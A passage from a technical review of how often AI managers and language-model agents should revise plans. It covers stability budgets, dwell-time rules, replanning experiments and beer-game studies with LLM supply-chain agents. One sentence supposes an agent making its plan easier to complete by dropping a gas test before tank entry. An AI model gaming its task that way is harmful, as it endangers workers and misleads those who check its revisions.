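| Delay, 2.5 × τ̄ | 2.5 × 0.03 = 0.075 | 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.500 |
| Switching, ln 2.2 ÷ dwell time | 0.788 ÷ 4.0 = 0.197 | 0.788 ÷ 0.4 = 1.971 |
| Margin left | +0.217 | −4.662 |

In the simulation, the stable case settles and the unstable case diverges.

The times are in seconds, but every term is a rate, so the same calculation works in hours. The stable case would then be a department where disturbances halve in about 70 minutes, the manager changes the plan every four hours, and the total delay is under two minutes. In the unstable case, the manager would change the plan every 24 minutes, with a delay of 12 minutes. These figures only illustrate the scale, since no one has measured these constants for a workforce.

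The budget is most useful for showing how one change reduces the room for another. With no adaptation or delay, the shortest dwell time it allows is 0.788/0.609, or about 1.3 seconds. The adaptation and delay of the stable case raise this to 1.9 seconds. If the delay alone then rises from 0.03 to 0.20 seconds, adaptation and delay together use 0.620, more than the whole budget of 0.609. The formula then can't guarantee stability, however slow the switching.

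In a company, different people may control these terms. An IT department might add a review tool that slows each decision, while another team lets the AI manager adapt faster. Each change could look harmless to the people who made it. Eslami and Yu note that when several agents control the terms, generally none of them can check the condition alone. They suggest a shared budget or a supervisor for the whole. In a safety control hierarchy, somebody would then have to approve changes of speed at every level, including changes that affect only software.

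### Testing the budget

The two matrices in the simulation show how switching between two safe modes can be unsafe. The state variables x₁ and x₂ start at 0 and 1. Mode 1 drives x₁ negative, which then pulls x₂ down. After 1.4 seconds, x₁ is at −0.55 and x₂ has fallen to 0.52. Mode 2 alone would also have brought x₂ down, but by making x₁ positive. A negative x₁ pushes x₂ up in mode 2, so if the agent switches at 1.4 seconds, x₂ climbs to 1.26 in the next 0.4 seconds. The change mode 1 made to x₁ is therefore harmful in mode 2, which is worse than in the repair example, where the preparation for one plan was only useless under the other.

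The simulation is much weaker as a test of the budget. Eslami and Yu say that their condition is sufficient and conservative, so a positive margin guarantees that the system settles, but a negative one doesn't show that it will diverge. Yet they also call the sign of the margin a reliable leading indicator of instability. Their own equations give reason to doubt this, because the parameter that the agent adapts never enters the printed equation for the state, so adaptation can't disturb x₁ or x₂. An agent that adapted at the unstable case's rate but never switched could still settle, even though its margin would be about −2.2 before any deduction for delay.

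The unstable case also changes adaptation, delay and switching at once, so it can't show that they share a margin. Switching alone is enough to explain the divergence. Even with no delay or adaptation, the state roughly doubles every 0.8 seconds if the agent alternates between the two matrices every 0.4 seconds.

A separate simulation compares the theoretical threshold with the dwell time at which instability begins. Without adaptation or delay, the theoretical threshold is 1.30 seconds. The paper's text gives the simulated boundary as about 1.2 seconds, but the plot's caption gives it as about 1.35. A boundary of 1.35 seconds would mean that some switching diverges even though the theorem guarantees it is safe.

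Eslami and Yu estimate their constants from the eigenvalues of the matrices, which give the settling rates of each mode. γ is the slowest rate in mode 2, but they don't show how they obtained ν. Working through the printed matrices reveals two problems:

- Without the delayed influence that the simulation adds, regular alternation every 1.4 seconds makes the state grow by about 22 per cent per full cycle. It settles only above about 1.56 seconds. So γ = 0.609 and ν = 2.2 can't both satisfy the theorem's assumptions for these matrices.
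- The simulated system includes an influence from its own past state, which is still there when the delay is zero. With this included, regular alternation is safe above about 1.27 seconds, which agrees well with the simulated boundary. But mode 2 then settles at a rate of only about 0.10. If ν stayed at 2.2, the theoretical threshold would be 7.7 seconds, and the stable case would have a negative margin.

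The close match with 1.30 seconds therefore looks like a coincidence. This doesn't affect the theorem, but it suggests that engineers shouldn't set an AI manager's revision interval from eigenvalues alone.

The simulation also has only one agent and two state variables, and a simple rule based on the sign of x₁ sets the mode instead of a language model. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that constants such as L_θ may be hard to bound for a language model, and they leave out the effects of misread instructions.

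### Keeping a policy in force

Today's language models are often too slow to cause this problem in machinery. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a model chooses targets or settings every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller adjusts the machine every few milliseconds. But a maintenance crew responds much more slowly than a motor, and a model that revises its instructions every minute would be too fast for it. An AI manager of people would therefore need a deliberate limit on how often it changes its instructions.

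Eslami and Yu propose hysteresis, which means requiring more evidence to change a decision than to keep it. Suppose the agent computes a score that is positive when mode 1 looks better and negative when mode 2 does. If the agent switches whenever the score crosses zero, it may switch many times while the score hovers there. With hysteresis, it switches to mode 1 only when the score reaches h, and to mode 2 only when the score falls to −h. The score must therefore change by at least 2h between switches, so if it changes at a rate of at most M, the time between switches (the dwell time) is at least 2h/M. If h is 30 points and the score changes by at most 2 points a minute, the agent would stay in each mode for at least half an hour.

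Hespanha and Morse analyse a rule that compares error records instead. The supervisor replaces the current controller only when its recorded error is at least 1 + h times that of the best alternative. In their setting, this gives an average dwell time of

ln(1 + h)/(2λm),

where m is the number of controllers and λ is the rate at which the supervisor forgets old errors. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, applies the formula to company software agents, as a rough guide and not as a proof. With 8 options, a forgetting rate of 0.0005 per second and a required improvement of 10 per cent, the average dwell time is only about 12 seconds. To reach five minutes by raising h alone, the required improvement would have to be about 1,000 per cent, at which point the manager would almost never abandon a poor plan. Making the supervisor's memory 25 times as long would have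 the same effect with h still at 10 per cent.

Both rules depend on a well-behaved score or error record. Du and Chan note that a language model can give different answers to identical prompts. If the score is the model's own opinion of two plans, it could jump from −50 to 50 between calls. M then has no useful limit, and hysteresis does not guarantee any particular dwell time.

A separate timer doesn't have this weakness. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) describes a dwell-time filter that sits between the algorithm that chooses a controller and the process. The algorithm can change its choice at every step, but the filter keeps each controller in force for at least τ steps, where

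τ > log κ/log(1/ρ).

Here κ is how much a disturbance can grow at first under a new controller. The factor by which it then shrinks at each step is ρ, which is unrelated to the adaptation rate. If a disturbance can triple and then shrinks by 10 per cent a step, the filter has to wait 11 steps. For an AI manager, the filter could be ordinary software that the manager has no authority to change.

The wait can also help the manager learn. In *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (2026), the interval between switches is long enough to collect the measurements that identify a destabilising controller. In the repair example, two days of data on either plan would cover only preparation, and a manager that judged the plans on that data would reject both.

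But a minimum dwell time also keeps a bad policy in force. If a plan is overfilling a tank, half an hour is too long to wait before withdrawing it. Hespanha and Morse warn that in nonlinear systems the state can go to infinity before the supervisor may switch again, which is why designers of such systems have mostly preferred hysteresis.

Goujon proposes that a policy change that lets agents do more must respect the dwell time, while one that restricts them takes effect immediately. His book is a conceptual preprint without measurements, but arithmetic gives the idea some support. If a manager alternates between a strict and a loose policy, every second change is a loosening, so a limit of one loosening per four hours allows at most two changes per four hours over the long run. The average dwell time is then at least two hours. The required wait must therefore be twice as long as a wait applied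 to every change to guarantee the same average.

Goujon argues for the exemption on the grounds that refusing an action creates no new security risk. This is plausible for access to software, but often wrong for a hazardous process. An order to stop all pumps is restrictive, but it could cause a reactor to overheat. An exemption for a chemical plant would have to name particular safe states instead of covering every restriction.

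### Several versions of a plan at once

In a hierarchy, a new plan takes time to pass from one level to the next, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that everyone changes policy at the same moment. Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, study a controller that learns late both the state of the process and which mode is in force. They show that the system is still stable if the delays are short enough and the average dwell time is long enough. When the dwell time is shorter than the delay, parts of the system can be several policy changes behind.

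Suppose a plan takes 30 minutes to pass from the AI manager through a shift supervisor and a team leader to the technicians, with 10 minutes for each of the three levels. If the manager revises the plan every 5 minutes, about six versions are in circulation at any time, and the four parties never all work from the same one. When the manager issues version 12, the supervisor is starting on version 10, the team leader on version 8 and the technicians on version 6. If the manager revised the plan hourly, they would all share one version for the second half of each hour. In general, they share a single version for a fraction of the time equal to 1 − (transit time/revision interval), or zero if the interval is shorter than the transit time.

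This creates combinations of plans that nobody has tested. Engineers may have checked that each of two plans is safe when everyone follows it. But if the manager and the three levels below can each be following either plan, there are 16 combinations, and 14 of them mix the two. For instance, version 6 might send a chemical through pump 1 while workers repair pump 2, and version 10 might do the reverse. The supervisor, reading version 10, gives a contractor permission to open pump 1 for repair while the technicians, reading version 6, are still running it. In STAMP terms, the supervisor's process model is wrong about the pump, although he has read his instructions correctly and no equipment has failed.

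Machines below an AI manager would receive plans faster than people would, but not necessarily at the same time as each other. Software might load version 12 of a plan within a second while the technicians beside it are still using version 6. Faster automation in only part of the hierarchy could therefore widen the gap between versions. If transit times vary, an older plan could also arrive after a newer one and overwrite it.

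The manager could instead give each plan a start time 30 minutes ahead, so that all levels change together. This removes the mismatch if every level receives the plan on time, but everyone acts on information that is at least half an hour old. That delay reduces the same stability margin and lowers the gain that the manager can safely use. Common start times don't reduce the number of changes either. The technicians would still receive a new plan every 5 minutes, and if they take 20 minutes to isolate a pump and make it safe to open, three more plans would take effect before they finished.

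## Experiments on how often an AI agent should revise its plan

The stability conditions contain constants that nobody has measured for a workforce, such as how much a change of plan disturbs the work. Researchers have measured something related in language-model agents, which are programs that repeatedly give a language model the state of a task and carry out the action the model outputs. Many agents also write a plan in ordinary language and refer to it while they act. An experimenter can keep the model and the task the same and vary only the number of actions between plan revisions.

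The results conflict. Depending on the study, the best agent replanned before every action, every few actions, or only after a failure.

### Planning never, sometimes or always

*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Llama-3.3-70B on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The player gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures, and its score depends on how many of 22 achievements it unlocks. The model had no special training for the game. One version never planned, and the others wrote a new plan at fixed intervals. Each version played 100 games.

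| New plan | Score (maximum 1) | Average tokens (word fragments) generated |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 actions | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Before every action | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four actions worked best. Planning before every action used more than three times as much text and scored barely higher than not planning at all. The differences are modest, since a difference of 0.036 on this scale amounts to less than one achievement.

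Paglieri and colleagues divide the cost of planning into computation, time and instability. They write the cost of instability as

C_noise = k_noise · f_p · (1 − Q̄_p),

where f_p is how often the agent plans, Q̄_p is the average quality of its plans, and k_noise is a constant. If every plan were perfect, Q̄_p would be 1 and frequent planning would cause no instability. The worse the plans are, the more each extra revision hurts. They did not estimate k_noise or fit the formula to data, so it states their hypothesis and isn't a measured law.

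Their evidence for instability comes from a second task, in which the agent must find a route through a network but sees only the connections near its current position. They count a backtrack each time the agent returns to the node it was on two steps earlier. The agent that planned before every move backtracked the most, and it reached the target less often than agents that planned at moderate intervals. Its behavior resembles that of the maintenance manager who kept abandoning half-prepared repairs.

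However, backtracking is an imperfect measure of instability. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot, presumably because they were wandering, and an agent that reaches a dead end has to turn round. Paglieri and colleagues also suggest that too much reasoning and longer prompts may have distracted the model, either of which could lower its score even if each new plan were the same as the last.

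The pattern varied between models. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B got sharply worse on Crafter as it planned more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also did badly there when it planned before every action, but partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers for its built-in reasoning. On the network task, Gemini did better with no plan, or with one plan at the start, than with frequent plans. Paglieri and colleagues think the task was too easy for Gemini to need planning.

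Models told to "plan only when necessary" tended to plan either always or never, so the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to decide when to plan. It was first trained to imitate 1,024 games in which the larger Llama planned every 2 to 12 actions, then trained further by playing with rewards for good scores. It planned less often as this second stage went on, and it reached a score of 0.387, slightly above the much larger model's best result. A model trained the same way without plans scored 0.298.

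Training sometimes failed to produce sensible timing. When the 8B model practised without first imitating examples, planning reduced its score from 0.274 to 0.210. In early trials, agents penalised for bad habits such as excessive planning frequently stopped planning. In later trials, small penalties on the length of plans reduced planning with little effect on the score. A company that penalised an AI manager for each revision would therefore need to check that the manager still revised its plan when it should.

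Even the successful agent did not follow its plans consistently. According to another language model that judged its games, it completed 20 per cent of its plans within 15 actions and replaced another 41 per cent for a good reason, such as meeting a monster. The other 39 per cent fit neither description, although some of those plans may have needed more than 15 actions.

### An agent that did best with constant revision

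In *PilotRL*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result on BabyAI, a set of simulated rooms in which an agent follows instructions to find and move objects. They used Llama-3.1-8B, which they had trained further. The model writes a numbered list of steps, takes an action, and then revises the remaining steps. The researchers varied how often it revised them.

| Plan revised | Success (%) | Average actions taken |
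|---|---|---|
| Every action | 68.24 | 15.8 |
| Every 2 actions | 62.57 | 18.2 |
| Every 5 actions | 53.28 | 24.5 |

Revising the plan every five actions instead of every action lowered the success rate by 14.96 percentage points and made the average route about 55 per cent longer. Lu and colleagues attribute this to outdated plans. With frequent revisions, the agent could correct an error before it led to others.

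The comparison favours constant revision, because the model revised its plan at every action throughout training and never practised with longer intervals. A fairer test would train a separate copy at each interval. The first stage of training also rewarded the model for following the current step of its plan. This helps when the plan is fresh, but it might make an agent follow an old plan into a wall that it would go round if it followed the plan less strictly.

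The success figure may also reflect efficiency, because the same 68.24 appears in the paper's main results as a score that combines task completion with efficiency. Some of the 15-point gap could therefore come from longer routes rather than failed tasks. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, assigned the scores, although human experts checked 30 of its judgements of the tested model on BabyAI and agreed with all of them.

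### Revising only after a failure

In both studies, the agents revised their plans at fixed intervals, whether or not anything had gone wrong. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that decides one action at a time with an agent that writes a complete plan and revises it only when an action fails. The agents answered questions by looking up facts. For example, to find out whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees, an agent must identify the parent company, look up both employee counts, and compare them.

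The experiment tested four models on five sets of questions, running each combination three times. In 17 of the 20 combinations, the accuracy of the two methods differed by less than 4 percentage points. The step-by-step agents read between 1.3 and 4.7 times as much text because they called the model before every action. They were no better at questions that needed long chains of look-ups.

Of the three larger differences, one favoured working step by step and two favoured complete plans. Qwen3, an open model, scored 61.5 per cent step by step and 51.7 per cent with complete plans on questions based on Wikipedia. Gemini-3-Flash scored 84.5 per cent with complete plans and 69.1 per cent step by step on one set of database questions, and 74.9 and 57.7 per cent respectively on another.

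Gemini had trouble with repeated look-ups. On the second of these sets, its step-by-step version made the same look-up more than once, with identical wording, in 35.8 per cent of questions, while the version with complete plans never did. Otani and colleagues suspect that an agent that must write out the whole remaining plan after a failure is more likely to change its approach, whereas one that chooses only the next action may try the same thing again. So an AI manager that reconsiders its decisions every minute doesn't necessarily recover from mistakes faster.

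These tasks suit complete plans because the facts in a database don't change while the agent works. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to stable, well-defined tasks, and say that step-by-step planning may still be better for exploration. Their rule triggers a revision only after a clear sign of failure, such as a look-up that returns nothing valid, so a wrong answer that looks valid doesn't trigger one. A manager that revised its plan only after a reported failure could be misled by an absence of bad news, as Walkerton's health officials were.

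*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tests whether revising a plan helps, but not how often an agent should revise it. The agents attempted 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the customer's home store. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote a list of subgoals and then tried to achieve each one by clicking and typing. If a subgoal kept failing, the model could revise the list once.

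The revised plans were less like those of human experts. For plans in ordinary language, the share of the model's steps that matched a human step fell from 70.6 to 65.0 per cent. For plans in PDDL, a formal planning language, that share stayed at 84.6 per cent, but the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2 to 14.5 per cent. Yet the agents completed more subgoals and tasks with the revised plans. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model wrote more workable plans once it had explored the site.

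This is good evidence for letting an agent revise a plan that has failed. But an agent can also complete more of its subgoals by leaving out a difficult one. The rise in completed tasks suggests that this doesn't fully explain the result, although GPT-5-nano also judged whether each task was complete. In a chemical plant, an agent might make its plan easier to complete by leaving out a gas test before someone enters a tank. Anyone checking an AI manager's revisions would need to look at what each one leaves out as well as whether the new plan works.

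A new plan can also be the wrong remedy. Even with plans based on the experts' steps, GPT-5-nano succeeded at only 36.4 per cent of tasks, mainly because it clicked the wrong things or failed to detect that a click had done nothing. A manager who replanned after every such failure would disrupt the work without fixing the cause.

### When planning takes time

Crafter pauses while the agent plans, so a slow plan costs nothing in the game. Robots and chemical plants don't pause. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, measured the delay in simulated robots and drones. Each time an agent replans, the language model has to read the task, the recent history, reports of failures and messages from other agents. If K agents each add n tokens per step, then after t steps the model has to read

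N = N₀ + K·n·t

tokens, where N₀ is the length of the original instructions. With 20 tokens per agent per step, one agent adds 2,000 tokens in 100 steps and eight agents add 16,000. Part of the model's computation grows roughly with the square of the length, so a manager with many subordinates could slow down considerably during a shift.

In a navigation task with a deadline of 2.5 seconds for each new plan, agents with no limit on replanning missed the deadline 85.5 per cent of the time but still completed every task. When Liu and colleagues added a program that removed less useful text from the model's input, missed deadlines fell to 4.7 per cent and the agents were just as successful. A plant could similarly meet its production targets while its AI manager's instructions were nearly always late, and the problem would become apparent only when a hazard needed a quick response. Liu and colleagues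 warn that slow replanning delays the work and can trigger more replanning.

BRACE, a controller by Liu and colleagues, limits how often an agent replans. When something prompts a revision, BRACE allows it only if at least δ steps have passed since the last call to the planner and at least ω steps since the plan last changed. The second limit is a minimum dwell time. If ω is 10 and an action fails 7 steps into a new plan, the agent has to continue with that plan for 3 more steps. BRACE can relax these limits after repeated failures, which makes it less likely to keep an agent on a bad plan. But the minimum dwell time then no longer holds, perhaps when the process is most disturbed. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the limits guarantee stability.

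These experiments also track churn, the rapid replacement of plans, and the time agents spend waiting for one another. Both matter more in a group, because a new plan for one robot can leave another waiting for a part that is no longer coming.

In a harder task with several robots, agents failed if they never revised their plans or if they replanned without limits. With BRACE and the text-cutting program, agents succeeded 80 per cent of the time and missed 4.6 per cent of deadlines. This supports replanning within limits, but the successful version changed both when agents revised their plans and how much text the model had to read, so the comparison doesn't show how much the timing contributed.

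### Stale plans and unstable plans

A simple calculation helps to explain why the studies disagree. Suppose a plan gets worse as it ages, so that each action costs d more points than the one before it, and that every revision costs c points in disruption. If the agent revises every k actions, its average loss per action is

d(k − 1)/2 + c/k.

The first term is the loss from stale plans. The second is the loss from instability, and has the same form as the formula of Paglieri and colleagues, with c equal to k_noise·(1 − Q̄_p). The total is smallest when k is close to √(2c/d). With c at 8 and d at 1, the loss per action is 8 points if the agent revises before every action, 3.5 if it revises every fourth action, and 8 if it revises every sixteenth. Revising before every action is best only if the loss from a revision (c) is less than the loss from one action's worth of ageing (d).

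None of the studies estimated c or d, but their tasks plausibly differ in both:

- **How fast plans age.** In BabyAI, a plan can list individual moves, and a single wrong turn may make the rest useless. The facts in a database stay the same, so a correct plan for looking them up remains correct.
- **How good each new plan is.** Lu and colleagues trained their model to write better plans, whereas the Llama model in the Crafter test had no such training. Its revisions were probably more likely to replace a good plan with a worse one.
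- **What a change costs.** The BabyAI agent kept its earlier steps and edited the rest, which is a small change. An agent that gives up one route through a network for another has to walk back.

Paglieri and colleagues also argue, without testing it, that detailed plans go out of date faster than general ones. This supports the link between generality and revision that Rasmussen and Leveson left implicit.

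The explanation fits the results, but it was proposed after they were known. The studies used different models, tasks and scores, and none of them varied the speed of change, the quality of plans and the overhead of revision separately within one task. It is also unclear how the best revision frequency will change as models improve. Better plans should make frequent revision less harmful, but Gemini-3-Flash, one of the stronger models in the look-up study, most clearly did better with complete plans.

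c is likely to be much larger for an AI that manages people than for one that plays a game. In the maintenance example, each switch between plans A and B lost 20 repairs. If following an older plan meant losing one more repair a day for each day of its age, the best interval between revisions would be about six days. An engineer who tested the same manager in a simulation where crews could switch instantly would find no reason to wait even an hour.

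### From one agent to a manager and a crew

In most of these experiments, one model both plans and acts, so a new plan doesn't have to be communicated to anyone else, no crew needs retraining, and no one is still following the previous version. The experiments therefore leave out much of the disruption that a change of plan would cause in a human workforce.

In one test, Lu and colleagues trained one copy of a model to plan and another to act, and compared the pair with a single model trained for both roles. Over six tasks and three models, the pair scored 65.7 on average and the single model 69.6. The pair also skipped the final stage of training, in which the single model practised both roles together, so lack of practice could explain part of the gap. Even so, the result suggests that a planner does worse when the agent carrying out its plans may not interpret them as the planner would.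 The test did not vary how often the planner revised its plan.

Paglieri and colleagues also had a person do the planning for their trained agent in Crafter. The person gave the agent one plan for each stage: find iron, choose a place for a workshop, build it, then make a pickaxe and collect a diamond. The agent chose every individual move. After about 20 attempts, it collected the diamond, which it had never done on its own. A slow upper level set general goals and a fast lower level worked out the details, much as Rasmussen recommends. But the demonstration had no comparison, so it doesn't show whether the person would have done worse by changing the plan more often.

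A closer test would have a manager send plans to separate workers who need time to change over and are affected by one another's decisions, as players are in supply-chain simulations such as the beer game. It would vary the revision interval and record how often the workers broke a safety limit, which average scores can obscure. In Crafter, a player's death ends only one game out of a hundred, so an agent that died slightly more often could still have the best average if it did well in the other games. Plant operators would need to know how often each revision interval led to a disaster, even if the interval with the fewest disasters was not the most productive.

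## Simulations of supply chains and production schedules

An agent that plays Crafter alone never has to deal with another manager's reaction to its decisions. Operations researchers have simulated chains of managers since the 1960s, largely to explain why factories alternate between shortages and gluts. Their simulations measure stock and money and contain no hazards, but they include several decision makers with delays between them. Simulations of factory schedules also include an upper level that revises plans for the levels below.

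### The beer game

The best-known of these simulations is the beer game, which MIT developed to teach management students. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week the retailer sells beer to customers and orders more from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Beer arrives at least three weeks after a player orders it, and later if the supplier has run out. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy, so the others must guess demand from the orders they receive. Holding a case costs 50 cents a week, and owing one to a customer costs a dollar.

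*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed 11 games played by 44 students and executives. Customers bought 4 cases a week until week 5 and 8 a week from then on. The factories' orders nevertheless peaked at 32 cases a week on average, and their variance was 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders. Operations researchers call this growth in swings from customer to factory the bullwhip effect. Stocks ran out and then piled up in a cycle of about 21 weeks. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simulated team that followed a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

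The same rule, with different settings, describes most of what the players did:

order = expected demand + α(S′ − S − β·SL), or zero if this is negative.

S is the player's stock minus any backlog, SL is the beer on order that has not arrived, and S′ is the player's target. α is the gain, and β is the share of the outstanding orders that the player takes into account. Costs in the simulation were lowest when α and β were both 1, so that the player corrected the whole gap every week but counted everything already on order. The players' average β was only 0.34. Sterman compares a player who ignores outstanding orders to a restaurant customer who, still hungry, orders another dinner each time the waiter passes.

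One factory player ignored outstanding orders (β = 0) and ordered 65 per cent of the shortfall each week (α = 0.65). Beer took three weeks to brew, so this player ordered almost twice the shortfall before any of it arrived. For a three-week lag, the delay equation for the technicians gives a stability limit at a gain of about 0.62. The distributor's orders had risen from 4 to 20 cases a week, and the factory's rose from 4 to 50. Another factory player counted all outstanding orders and corrected 35 per cent of the gap each week. That factory's orders swung less than those of the distributor it supplied.

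After the game, most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, they typically drew a steep rise followed by a collapse. He argues that this belief makes it harder to learn from experience, because players ask for better forecasts instead of changing how they order. The bullwhip effect still appeared when Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told every player the distribution of demand and removed the effect's usual commercial causes.

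The beer game models a chain of suppliers rather than a chain of command, since a wholesaler can't tell a retailer what to do, but its timing is still relevant. All four players decide once a week, while each decision takes three weeks or more to have its effect. There is therefore no time-scale separation between the players, and none of them waits for a neighbour to settle before deciding again.

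### Language models as supply-chain managers

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (May 2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave all four roles to language models. Each week, the model running a firm received the firm's stock, backlog, incoming order and last delivery, and replied with the number of cases to order. The researchers ran each setup 30 times and compared the costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech.

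| Who placed the orders | Cost of a 20-week game |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 |
| Student teams, mean | 3,207 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 |
| Student teams, median | 1,735 |
| Qwen | 728 |
| Qwen, with a budget limit and current customer demand | 652 |

The last row is the source of the paper's main claim, that AI agents can cut costs by up to 80 per cent. The claim uses the students' mean cost, which four very expensive games pulled up. The median, calculated here from the eleven results listed in the paper, is about half as large, and GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick had higher costs than the median. However, Qwen with both aids beat even the best student team, whose costs were 695.5. It is unclear which Qwen model this was, because it is Qwen-3 4B in the text and Qwen2.5 3B in the table of costs.

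Long and colleagues also left out one student team with costs of 208,920. If that figure wasn't a bookkeeping error, the worst failure by far came from a human team. Bookkeeping errors are common in the game. Sterman discarded the records of all but 11 of about 48 games because of them, and he noticed that the most extreme games were slightly more likely to contain them.

The agents' costs varied widely between runs, even though customer demand, instructions and starting stock were identical in every run. In 25-week games, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. Qwen's costs averaged 1,585, and its worst run cost 2,847.

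Long and colleagues call this problem "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a firm's orders vary from week to week within one game. Agent bullwhip concerns how much the order for a given week varies between games that should be the same. It occurs when

Var(q_k,t) > Var(q_k−1,t),

where q_k,t is the order that firm k places in week t, firm k − 1 is its customer, and the variance is across runs. Qwen's retailers ordered nearly the same amounts in every run, its wholesalers varied more, and its distributors and factories varied most. The differences also tended to grow as a game went on. If a retailer happens to order 6 cases in one run and 4 in another, the two wholesalers have different stocks the following week and face different decisions. The spread appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week.

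Asking the model 10 or 100 times for each order and using the most common answer did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the model's ordering policy is at fault, rather than random variation in its answers. But both must play a part, because a policy with no randomness would produce the same orders in every identical run. More plausibly, a small random difference starts the divergence, and a policy that overreacts to backlogs enlarges it. An engineer who tested an AI manager once and saw it settle would therefore have weak evidence that it would settle again.

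Two remedies worked better. A budget that capped a firm's total spending at twice total customer demand lowered Qwen's average cost in the 25-week games by 22 per cent and its worst cost by 45 per cent. The cap limits how much the agent can correct before the first deliveries arrive, though the agent still decides just as often. Further training on simulated games lowered the average cost from 1,585 to 952 and the worst from 2,847 to 1,353. This worked when one model learned from the experience of all four firms, but when the researchers trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. A company that tuned the AI at each level of a hierarchy to that level's own targets might get a similar result.

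Stronger reasoning helps, but it doesn't remove the bullwhip effect. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 with two models that are stronger at reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Customer demand varied randomly between 0 and 8 cases, and each setup ran for 32 games of 20 weeks. The stronger models had lower costs and steadier orders, but the reported increase in order variance along the chain was 80 per cent with DeepSeek-R1, 82 per cent with DeepSeek-V3, and 74 per cent with either GPT model.

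Jiang and colleagues describe their agents as much steadier than people, though a few disastrous human games account for most of the difference, as with the Georgia Tech students. The median order variance was 18.7 for DeepSeek-V3 and 23.1 for GPT-4.1, compared with 20.5 and 30.9 for human players at two universities. Only the stronger models, with medians of 12.3 and 13.9, were clearly steadier than a typical person.

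The two studies had different results on what information helps the agents. Jiang and colleagues found that orders became steadier in all four groups when agents could see the stock and backlogs of other firms. Long and colleagues report that data on stock and outstanding orders helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse, whereas knowing current customer demand lowered costs for every model they tested. The studies used different models and demand patterns, and either could explain the difference. A designer can't assume that an AI manager will make good use of a record of its own outstanding orders just because it can see one.

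Instructions to be careful can also backfire. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* by Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), risk-averse agents ordered extra stock to avoid running out, and their supply chain had the largest swings, while risk-neutral agents had the smallest. An AI manager told to avoid any shortage of safety inspectors might likewise keep requesting more and take them from other safety work.

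### Ordering weekly or daily

Sterman's study and the three studies of language models all fixed the revision interval at one simulated week or period, so they can't show whether agents would do better or worse by ordering more often. A simplified mathematical model in Long and colleagues' paper gives some idea of what to expect.

In this model, each firm forecasts demand by moving its old forecast a fraction λ of the way towards the latest order it has received. It then orders enough to have θ periods of forecast demand either in stock or on the way, where θ is usually the delivery time plus one period. This firm counts everything on order, unlike Sterman's players. It still amplifies swings, because a forecast that rises by 1 case per period raises the target by θ cases all at once. If customer demand varies randomly from one period to the next, the variance of the retailer's orders is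 larger than that of demand by a factor of

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

Suppose delivery takes two weeks. A firm that orders weekly has a θ of 3, and with λ at 0.2 the factor is 2.6. If the firm orders daily, θ becomes 15, and the factor rises to 17 if the firm still moves its forecast a fifth of the way towards each new figure. Lowering λ to 0.03, so that the forecast moves by about a fifth over a whole week, brings the factor down to about 2.1, slightly lower than with weekly orders. As with the technicians and their day-old reports, ordering often is harmless if the firm responds less strongly each time.

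Random differences in the agents' own decisions grow in the same way. At 2.6 per step, random variation in the retailer's target makes the orders of the factory three steps away vary at least six times as much, measured by standard deviation. The model is only a guide, since it allows negative orders and assumes that each firm follows a fixed formula. A language model has no λ that an engineer can set, and it is an open question whether it would respond less strongly to each report if someone asked it for an order every hour. This would be easy to test in the beer game.

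### How a changed plan spreads through a parts list

Factory scheduling is closer to a safety control hierarchy, because the planner at the top sets the work of the departments below. The planner keeps a master production schedule, which lists how many products the factory will finish in each period. Material requirements planning (MRP) software then works backwards through the parts list to calculate when each department must start and when buyers must order materials.

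A hypothetical factory makes pumps that each contain one motor and two seal units, and each seal unit contains four rings. It takes three weeks to assemble a pump, three to make a seal unit, and three to obtain a motor or a batch of rings. For pumps due in week 10, the factory starts assembly in week 7 and work on the seal units in week 4, so it must order the rings by week 1.

If the planner adds 15 pumps to week 10, the factory needs 15 more motors, 30 more seal units and 120 more rings. If the planner makes this change in week 1, the factory only has to place larger orders. By week 3, it is two weeks too late to order the rings in the normal way, so the factory has to pay for fast delivery or take rings meant for another product, which then runs short and has to be rescheduled. If the planner cancels the extra pumps a week later, the factory has rings it doesn't need and perhaps a crew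 with nothing to do.

Manufacturers call such excessive changes "nervousness". *Master production scheduling make-to-stock products* (Sridharan and Berry, 1990) describes it as a frequent obstacle to running an MRP system well. Maintenance plans can have the same problem. A tank inspection may depend on scaffolding, draining, a gas test and a rescue team on standby. An AI manager that moved the inspection by a day would change the work of four groups, some of which would have to postpone other jobs.

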